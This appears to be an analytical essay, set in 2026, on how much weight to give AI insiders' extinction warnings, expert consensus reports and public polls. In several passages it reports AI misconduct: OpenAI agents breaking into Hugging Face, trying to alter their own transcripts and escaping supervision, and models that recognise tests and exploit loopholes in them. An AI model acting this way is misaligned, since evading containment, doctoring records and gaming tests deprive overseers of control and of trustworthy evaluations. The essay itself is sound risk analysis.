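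Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects his posts and the replies. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, said the worry was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought AI could go badly in several ways but said he didn't know what probability he would give to extinction.

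In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) called for AI development to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026), a reprinted Reuters analysis. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company should set its own pace, because legal liability already gives it a strong reason to prevent harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected a pause.

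Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people can control advanced AI, released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high.

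### What insiders know

An employee may have used a model months before its release, seen the results of internal tests, and heard what colleagues say in private. The 2024 letter says that companies hold a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments.

William Saunders, one of those signers, distinguishes risk-related concerns from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A risk-related concern is an argument that a system causes or could cause harm. Confidential information includes internal discussions, details of safety systems, and trade secrets that would help a competitor copy the product. An employee can publish a concern without revealing anything confidential, but outsiders might then learn no more than a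 well-read academic could have told them. Contracts forbid employees to disclose the confidential facts that make insiders especially worth hearing.

The public warnings contain some facts and many opinions:

| Who | Reported as fact | Offered as opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the 2024 letter | Confidentiality agreements stop staff from voicing concerns | Loss of control could lead to extinction |
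| Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* | Leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research | Progress could outrun human control |
| Coxon | Models recognise when people are testing them, and colleagues admit fear in private | The companies are gambling with people's lives |
| Hubinger | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% |
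| Amodei | AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | In 6–12 months, such a swarm of agents could take over the internet |

Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling a future system is easy to believe, because he is in a good position to know and it embarrasses his employer. The admission supports his concern but not his number, since the lack of a plan doesn't show how likely that system is to kill anyone. He later said that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express.

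Coxon's remark about testing matters because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Outside researchers can check his claim by looking for the same behaviour in released models.

Readers can't check a claim about unpublished results. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay on 6 September that internal results had made him more confident that AI could soon drive its own improvement. Readers have only his description of how the results affected him, so the limit on testimony from a partly reliable source applies here.

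The best-documented facts come from the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate it. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. There is hard data on AI systems escaping supervision, though not behind the researchers' percentages, so Financial Express was only partly right that the researchers' warnings had no hard data behind them.

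The same incidents also show that insiders can be poorly informed about some of the most relevant events inside their own companies. Cyprus Mail reports that most of the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened without the companies' knowledge, months before the companies disclosed them.

Coxon's claim about his colleagues' private fears is testimony about other people's opinions, and he qualified it himself. Later in the same thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well. An anonymous poll of all staff would be better evidence than his impressions, and it should be feasible, since the blogger Zvi reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect its Claude model to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2027.

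### The hype objection

When the warnings of September 2026 appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that could be well above $1 trillion. Sceptics quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* said that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* likewise said that claiming your product could destroy the world is effective advertising. The warnings also put few current sales at risk, because the danger they describe lies in future models.

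Alarm could also help the established companies if it leads to regulation, because they can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than start-ups can. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, cynics suggest that the companies want regulation that makes it harder for new competitors to emerge. Chinese state media accused Amodei of trying to protect an American monopoly, and he does want to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

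A company that benefits from alarm can hire people who are sincerely alarmed and leave them free to talk, so no one has to lie. Its employees would then issue warnings whether or not the danger was real, so the warnings would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and provide little evidence of danger. Showing that individual employees mean what they say does little to answer this version of the objection.

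Some evidence fits the view that warnings about AI help companies attract investors. Quartz had interpreted an earlier essay by Amodei on AI risk as partly a "positioning statement". After ten days of warnings about extinction, OpenAI was considering a funding round that would double its valuation to $1.5 trillion. But OpenAI had also just released its most capable model, Astra, which gave investors an obvious reason to pay more, so the higher valuation doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

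Much of what the employees said would make poor advertising. Coxon accused two companies of recklessness, and Hubinger said his own had no plan for its most important safety problem. Customers, regulators and future plaintiffs can use such statements against the companies. The worry also predates the share sales. Amodei and Paul Christiano published their paper on AI safety in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and researchers with no shares in either company, such as Stuart Russell, give similar warnings. This is strong evidence against the idea that the companies invented the danger to sell shares, but weaker evidence against the idea that they promote an existing worry because it suits them.

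Financial incentives can also lead people to understate the risk. Every month of delay costs a company revenue and may let a rival overtake it. The 2024 signers wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Coxon said that executives use calmer words with the press than in private. Zuckerberg and Huang both have large commercial interests in fast progress, which is a reason to discount their reassurance at least as much as Amodei's alarm. Zvi also reports that Anthropic circulated a draft law in Congress that was weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. If he is right, this counts against the view that the company wants the heaviest possible regulation, although a weak law can still hurt small competitors.

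Given these pressures, the head of an AI company gains most by saying that AI is enormously powerful, and dangerous in careless hands, but that a responsible company can manage it. Amodei (2026) takes roughly this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "has to take this position", because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology in order to make it safer. Amodei may still be right and sincere, but he would have reason to say this whether or not it was true, so his statement is weak evidence. An executive's statement that the risk was unmanageable, or that concern about it was overblown and his safety staff unnecessary, would be stronger evidence.

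### What a costly warning shows

A costly signal is a statement or act that would harm the interests of someone who doesn't mean it. Suppose an employee who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone gives a public warning with probability 0.3, whether doing so benefits or harms them. An insincere employee gives one with probability 0.1 when it benefits them, for instance by bringing attention or raising the value of their shares, but only 0.01 when it harms them. The likelihood ratio in favour of sincerity is then 0.3/0.1 = 3 for a warning that benefits the employee and 0.3/0.01 = 30 for one that harms them.

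The ratio of 30 is a high estimate, because the sacrifice involved in speaking out also deters sincere employees. If only one in ten of them would still speak, the ratio falls to 10.

Sincerity is also different from accuracy. Suppose, with the first section's figures, that a listener starts at 2% and that an employee sincerely believes in the danger with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.2 if it is not. An expensive warning then has this probability if the danger is real:

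0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.184

If the danger is not real, the probability is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068. The warning is therefore only about 2.7 times as likely if the danger is real. The table shows what a listener should believe after one warning:

| | Chance that the employee is sincere | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 21% | 2% |
| After a warning that pays | 44% | 3.1% |
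| After an expensive warning | 89% | 5.2% |
| After a warning no insincere person would give | 100% | 5.8% |

An employee's sacrifice doubles the listener's confidence that the employee is sincere, but it raises confidence in the claim itself much less. However large the sacrifice, the warning is still one person's honest opinion, which can't raise the listener's estimate of the claim's probability above 5.8%.

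Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic when he quit. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left after four months, two months before any of the shares would have vested. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited those two months, kept the shares and posted the same thread. He did still own shares in OpenAI, though according to the contents list of Zvi's *AI #195* he has since pledged to donate his equity. His post also made him famous, with more than 115 million views, but a researcher little known outside AI circles could hardly have counted on that.

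Daniel Kokotajlo's case is clearer evidence of sincere concern. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he put millions of dollars in equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Leaving alone didn't put the money at risk, since he could have kept it by staying quiet. OpenAI says it has since reversed the policy, as Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reports. The reversal doesn't weaken the evidence, which depends on what Kokotajlo expected to lose when he refused.

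Resigning without such a sacrifice is weaker evidence of concern. People leave jobs for many reasons, skilled AI researchers can easily find new ones, and former employees usually keep the shares they have earned. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably left with their stock. Hinton, for example, left Google at the end of a long career.

An employee's decision to stay is harder to interpret. The job pays well whatever the employee believes, so staying is weak evidence either way about whether they think AI might kill everyone. Many people take it as proof that employees don't believe this, and ask why anyone who did would keep building the technology. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Coxon says people at Anthropic feel they must build the technology because nobody else will do it responsibly.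 Both explanations make sense, but someone who stayed for the salary would say the same things.

The risk a current employee takes by giving a warning depends on their boss. In 2024, nobody still at OpenAI signed openly. By July 2026, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and the head of Anthropic, so junior colleagues who signed risked little and may even have pleased someone senior. Most of those 1,386 signatures therefore probably deserve a ratio closer to 3 than to 30. Hubinger's post was probably riskier because it went well beyond the agreed text. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but he gave up nothing by saying so, because nobody can accept the offer.

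A chief executive's essay is weak evidence of concern unless it commits the company to a sacrifice. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, which is a real step, but the other parts of his plan depend on rivals and governments. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own. If a company stopped while its competitors carried on, that would be far stronger evidence of concern than any essay. Anthropic this year removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less careful rivals would take the lead. OpenAI did stop training its latest models for two weeks in August. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and Zvi, who is often critical of the company, agrees that it sometimes has.

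### Who speaks and who stays silent

Some people choose to work at Anthropic because they are worried about AI. Amodei writes that many of its recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Zvi adds that applicants may also mention such practices because they want the job. Either way, concern among the staff partly reflects who applied, and would be common even if nothing inside the company was alarming. Selection also reduces concern among staff, because people who think the technology is too dangerous to build mostly don't apply to any AI company, and some employees who come to that view leave.

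A warning is more informative when it comes from someone who was not hired to work on AI risk. Hubinger's job exists because people fear that AI will be hard to control. Coxon trained models to be more capable, and Pachocki leads research at a company that Coxon describes as less conscious of the danger. Coxon and Pachocki are less likely to have been selected for their concern, though neither was chosen at random.

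The Palisade interviews have this problem to an unusual degree. Palisade acknowledges in its project notes, as reported by SMARTmania, that the organisers recruited people through their contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had published only 12 of its 22 recorded interviews. Jeffrey Ladish, who appears as a former Anthropic employee, is also Palisade Research's executive director. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an earlier series of interviews with people in the field, similarly acknowledges that everyone interviewed already accepted, to some degree, that AI was an existential risk.

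The interviews can still show what worried insiders think and how they explain it. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers they should distrust her because the company pays her. But, like Alexander's 2015 list, the interviews can't show how common this worry is.

Employees' silence is hard to interpret because it has opposite causes. Some worried employees say nothing because of confidentiality agreements or fear of retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports employees who want to raise concerns, has surveyed staff at the leading companies about these barriers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Other employees are not worried and have little reason to say so in reply to a viral post about extinction. A few may see the danger and not mind it. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, told Qureshi about one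 who thought superintelligent AIs might deserve the future more than humans do. Sun doesn't think this view is common, but people who hold it are unlikely to sign warnings.

In the example of the expensive warning, about 18% of employees would speak up if the danger were real and 7% if it were not. If everyone judged independently, the silence of eight colleagues would be enough to cancel the evidence from one warning. But, as with the earlier open letters, nobody has published how many employees were asked to sign *Pacing the Frontier* or how many refused.

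The same people often speak out more than once. Nanda and Kokotajlo signed the 2024 letter and also appear in Palisade's videos, so the thirteen signers and twelve interviewees are at most 23 people. Staff also move between companies. Nanda went from Anthropic to DeepMind and Wang from DeepMind to Anthropic, while Coxon and Irving each worked at two of the three companies. Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, three of the six people who wrote the 2016 safety paper, are among the first twenty names on *Pacing the Frontier*, and Christiano, a fourth, publicly backed Coxon's warning. The warnings from rival companies are therefore not fully independent, since they come partly from one circle of colleagues who have discussed the subject for a decade.

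Zeteo presented nine experts who had spoken out within 72 hours, several of them in reply to Coxon's thread. They clearly influenced one another's decision to speak, but not necessarily one another's beliefs. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that preventing an AI catastrophe had been his day job. He held his view before Coxon posted, so the timing of his reply doesn't mean he took the view from Coxon.

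The insiders' opinions are probably most independent of one another on the speed of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their own unreleased models, so when Pachocki and Amodei both report that AI is speeding up AI research, they are drawing on partly separate evidence. But nobody at either company has observed a much more capable system, so their staff's opinions about whether one would escape control and kill people rest largely on arguments that outsiders can read too.

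## The International AI Safety Report and the comparison with climate science

Signatures and resignations show what individual experts believe. Experts can also review the evidence together and publish a single text, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done for climate science since 1990. The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

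### Who writes the report

Governments nominate advisers to the report but don't control its content. Bengio and colleagues say that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. Australia's nominee was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the report. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

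According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 writers, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, sends early drafts to outside specialists. The combined draft then goes to the panel, senior advisers, civil-society organisations, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decide which comments to use and have full discretion over the content, for which Bengio has ultimate responsibility. The report does not recommend policies.

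The IPCC gives governments more power over its text than the International AI Safety Report does. Government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, so the wording must be acceptable both to oil exporters and to countries threatened by rising seas. No government can strike a sentence it dislikes from the AI report, but that also means nobody can claim that governments have accepted its findings.

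Bengio, who chairs the report, is one of the best-known worried researchers, and Hinton and Stuart Russell are senior advisers. But the writers also include Sayash Kapoor, and the senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, who together argued that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. A disclaimer says that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor, or any government, so it is a mistake to quote a sentence from it as the agreed view of 100 experts. The introduction says that contributors differ on some points, and it attributes to all of them only the belief that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary.

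### What the 2026 edition says

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". They judge that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so the tests could miss a dangerous capability.

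The International AI Safety Report considers three outcomes plausible for the pace of AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or stop, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if, for instance, AI systems speed up AI research. The report illustrates this range with four OECD scenarios, from stagnation to acceleration.

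Where experts disagree, the executive summary describes their positions. On jobs, for example, some economists expect new work to offset the losses, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages significantly. The summary doesn't report how many contributors favour each outcome, and it gives no probability for loss of control. Readers learn what the dispute is about, which a survey median can't show, but not whether half the field or a handful of people hold a given position.

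The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack somewhat weakens the report's judgement about current systems. But nobody has reported that OpenAI lost the ability to shut its agents down, so the incident does not meet the report's definition of loss of control.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that a consensus is evidence for a claim when the best explanation for the consensus is that the people who agree know the claim is true. This requires ruling out other explanations, such as luck, a shared bias, or a deliberate show of unity. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists published a consensus report on the dangers of radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists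 would otherwise take over the subject and that the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation.

One condition is that the people who agree must share standards, meaning the same thing by their terms and accepting the same kinds of evidence. Miller cites a 1994 United Nations conference on population, whose delegates could all accept phrases such as "reproductive rights" because each could interpret them differently. People who share standards need not agree about everything. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality but use the same equations, so their consensus covers the equations and their predictions.

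Another condition is that varied lines of evidence all seem to support the claim. Agreement among many different people isn't enough, because different influences can push them towards the same mistake. Miller's example is the old consensus that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

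The remaining condition is social diversity. Suppose several kinds of study all find that passive smoking is harmless, and tobacco companies helped fund every one of them. The evidence still appears to converge, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation for the agreement. The result would be more convincing if researchers without ties to the industry had also reached it.

Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree. A consensus that fails them may still be right, but then agreement is no extra reason to believe the claim, and people have to look at the evidence itself. Miller (2024) returns to the question in *Consensus, Controversy, and Coproduction*, including how to deal with dissenting scientists.

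### Why the climate consensus is strong

The best-known measure of agreement in climate science is a count of papers. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts published between 1993 and 2003 that used the phrase "global climate change". Three quarters of them explicitly or implicitly accepted that human activity was warming the planet, and none disagreed. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

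Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) did the same on a larger scale in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011:

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
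| Says the cause is uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Takes no position | 7,930 | 66.4% | – |

Critics objected that the 97% figure leaves out the two thirds of papers whose abstracts took no position. Cook and colleagues replied that scientists don't keep restating what their field accepts. Astronomy abstracts, for example, rarely mention that the Earth orbits the Sun. They also asked authors to rate their own papers. In those ratings, the share with no position fell to about 36%, and 97% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. Only about 14% of the authors responded, however, and the AI surveys also have low response rates.

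Other critics attacked the definition of agreement. Most of the endorsing abstracts didn't say how much of the warming humans had caused, and one group of critics counted only 41 that explicitly attributed most of it to humans. The economist Richard Tol questioned the consistency of the ratings and put the agreement at 91%, but he also wrote that he had no doubt the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming.

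The critics have a point about the exact percentage. If the case for human-caused warming depended on counting abstracts, it would be fairly weak, because papers share authors, data and methods. But people can also check the physical evidence that explains the agreement. Around 1860 the physicist John Tyndall measured how some gases absorb heat, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5–6 °C. The IPCC's likely range is now 2.5–4 °C. By the 2010s the planet was about 1.1 °C warmer than in the late 19th century. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the air near the surface has warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter Sun.

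Climate science meets Miller's conditions well. Researchers measure warming in the same units. Evidence from laboratory physics, thermometers, satellites, ice cores and ocean measurements supports the same conclusion. The scientists who accept it work in many disciplines and in countries with opposing interests.

### AI risk under the same conditions

The 97% from climate science is the share of papers that accept a claim, while the 5% or 10% from the AI surveys is the probability that a typical researcher gives to a catastrophe. The lower AI figures therefore do not show that AI researchers are far less convinced, because a field could agree unanimously that a risk is 5%.

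AI researchers' survey answers on the probability of extinction vary widely, so there is no consensus on that figure for Miller's conditions to explain. The surveys found much broader agreement that the risks deserve research, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes assessing the risk of losing control among its priorities.

AI researchers share some standards, such as how to score a model on a mathematics test, but they don't agree on what would count as evidence that AI is heading towards catastrophe. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that also published Lohn's brief, describes how people interpret the same facts differently. Some see researchers' use of AI tools as the beginning of machines improving themselves, while others compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

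There are several lines of evidence in 2026, but they bear on different questions:

| Line of evidence | Example | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to alter their own transcripts | AI systems can get past containment and act outside their instructions | Whether a system could escape human control permanently |
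| Behaviour in tests | Models recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | Passing a safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe | What the models would do with more power |
| Measured progress | AI systems complete longer research tasks | Very capable systems may come soon | Whether such systems would be dangerous |
| Theoretical argument | A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off | Why a capable system might resist people | Whether real systems have goals of this kind |

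In the climate case, many measurements bear on the same claim. If three independent lines of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 4, together they multiply the odds by 64. The case for an AI catastrophe is closer to a series of steps, all of which must hold. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. Strong evidence that AI is progressing quickly can't make up for weak evidence about what its goals would be.

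The lines of evidence also overlap. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, so it counts both as an incident and as behaviour in a test, and most of the data come from a few companies. However, long before anyone could build a machine that tried to resist control, theorists argued that machines might do so. Behaviour found in tests supports a theory that predicted it more than it supports an explanation invented afterwards. The support would be stronger if researchers had also counted the predictions that failed.

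The modest claim that the risks deserve study has the most socially diverse support, including company scientists, academics, government nominees from rich and poor countries, and sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan. Confidence in extreme outcomes is less evenly spread. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers may have seen more, or they may have chosen their jobs because they already expected such growth. In either case, there is not yet a diverse consensus on explosive growth, because opinion varies with employer.

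### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

One possibility the International AI Safety Report left open was a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. On 28 September 2026, 22 authors published a paper on that possibility. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration driven by AI itself that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves.

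They agree that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. Better AI systems would then do more research, which would produce still better systems. Against this, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. In a simplified model of fully automated research, the quality of AI software, A, grows at the relative rate

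growth rate = c × A^(λ − β), with r = λ/β

where c is a constant, λ (lambda) describes how much extra research labour helps, and β (beta) how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If r is above 1, λ exceeds β and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, progress slows.

The estimates the authors use average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months:

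4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on r, which researchers have estimated for three areas of AI. In two of them, the range that is 90% likely to contain the true value extends below 1. With β unchanged and r at 0.9, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion. The past data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, which may have inflated the estimates of r. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would hold progress back. They also say it is unclear how to measure A and hard to define precisely when an intelligence explosion has begun, so they lack some of the standards that Miller's account requires.

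They write that losing control could lead to a range of catastrophes, including extinction "at the extreme", but they don't predict an intelligence explosion or give a probability of extinction. They also say good outcomes are possible, such as medical cures and faster safety research. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to limit its speed, and prepare for the consequences.

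Readers who learn about the paper second-hand may get a stronger version of its claims. A Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, says that most research projects lasting months could be automated within two years, and presents this as the researchers' own judgement. The paper attributes a similar date to "some tentative extrapolations". *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI, gives "a speed limit on capabilities growth" as an example of what governments should urgently prioritise. The paper lists such limits among several requirements that governments should consider, and the authors warn that a government could abuse these powers to slow every company except its favourite.

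Scientists from rival companies accepted this text alongside academics and think-tank researchers, so one employer's interests explain it less easily than they would a statement from a single company. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, so their companies haven't endorsed it. The listed affiliations also don't always show where people work. The paper lists Dawn Song under the University of California, Berkeley, while 정 calls her a vice president at Meta.

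But the authors are far from independent. Six of the 22 also worked on the International AI Safety Report, and seven had co-written a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Ten had worked on at least one of the two. The paper cites only these two works for its statement that loss of control could lead to extinction, so treating all three as separate expert warnings would be double counting. Some of the main figures on automation come from an Anthropic report that Clark co-wrote. Yann LeCun took no part, according to *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, a Romanian article on HotNews.ro that relays The Guardian.

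The paper is better evidence that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility than that one is likely. Its authors agree on a mechanism and on what could stop it, and they show their calculations, so readers can judge the reasoning as well as who wrote it. *AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese financial report by 董, cites a 3 October post by Hinton saying that the idea is old but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. That is a large change of opinion, though these researchers were largely watching the same few companies.

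### Whether to wait for a consensus

Many people object that demanding a climate-style consensus about AI would be dangerous. The planet warmed over more than a century, so scientists had time to compare theory with measurements, but an intelligence explosion could be over in months. The paper ends with the warning that once one begins, "the window for action may close", a phrase Olson (2026) used in the headline *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. If the danger is extinction, the observation that convinced everyone would come too late to be useful.

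The history of climate policy supports this objection. Governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, when the IPCC's only full assessment had said the warming so far could be largely natural. The panel first found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995. Even for climate change, governments took a first step before today's consensus formed, though the convention set no binding limits on emissions.

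The opposite worry is that a lower standard would let in false alarms. Anyone who fears a new technology can say that there is no time to wait for proof, as Yudkowsky could have said about nanotechnology in 1999. Suppose people raise fears about 100 technologies and five of the dangers are real. A strict standard might catch one of the five in time and let in one of the 95 false alarms. A looser standard might catch four real dangers but let in 19 false alarms, so most of the alarms it let in would be false. It would still be the better standard if ignoring a real danger did more than six times as much harm as acting on a false alarm, because it would catch three more real dangers while letting in 18 more false alarms.

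The right standard of evidence therefore depends on the measure. Governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does is cheap and easy to reverse, so the existing evidence seems enough to justify it. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would do far more harm if the danger turned out not to be real, so it needs much stronger evidence.

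Urgency alone can't supply that case, because people dispute whether AI could suddenly accelerate. But some of the evidence could arrive before a consensus does. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, because this would allow better estimates of r. If AI took over most of the research at these companies and progress didn't speed up, that would be a good reason to worry less about an explosion. Faster progress with no increase in staff or computing power would be a reason to worry more, even if many experts still disagreed.

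## Polls of public concern about AI

The September 2026 paper has 22 authors, who know a great deal about AI. Most poll respondents don't, but advocates of regulation cite polls too. "Most people fear AI, so it must be dangerous" is an appeal to popularity, and a weak one, because the public has no experience of an AI catastrophe. But polls can also support the argument that companies shouldn't expose people to a risk those people refuse to take. That argument can succeed even if the public is bad at forecasting.

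### What recent polls found

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025 how likely it was that several predictions about AI would "come true at some point in the future". For the prediction "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely and 34% somewhat likely, a total of 53% after rounding. The other 47% called it unlikely. Respondents could not answer "not sure".

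CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, about a week after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, and they were optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

Two other polls covered the speed of AI development. In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The survey found that 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slow, and 27% said about right. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds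 of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% had said "too quickly" in a February survey.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. The paper also reports that in various polls around 60% of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI.

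### How the question changes the answer

The 53% is weak evidence that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. Only 47% of the same respondents expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, and destroying humanity would surely count as one. The difference may arise because respondents could answer "not sure" or "equally positive and negative" to the question about effects but not to the one about destruction.

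Their other answers are also hard to reconcile. 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% must have said both. Many people probably used "somewhat likely" to mean "this could happen" rather than "this will probably happen".

Pollsters have put the question about extinction in several other ways:

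| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| POLITICO, September 2026 | How large the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
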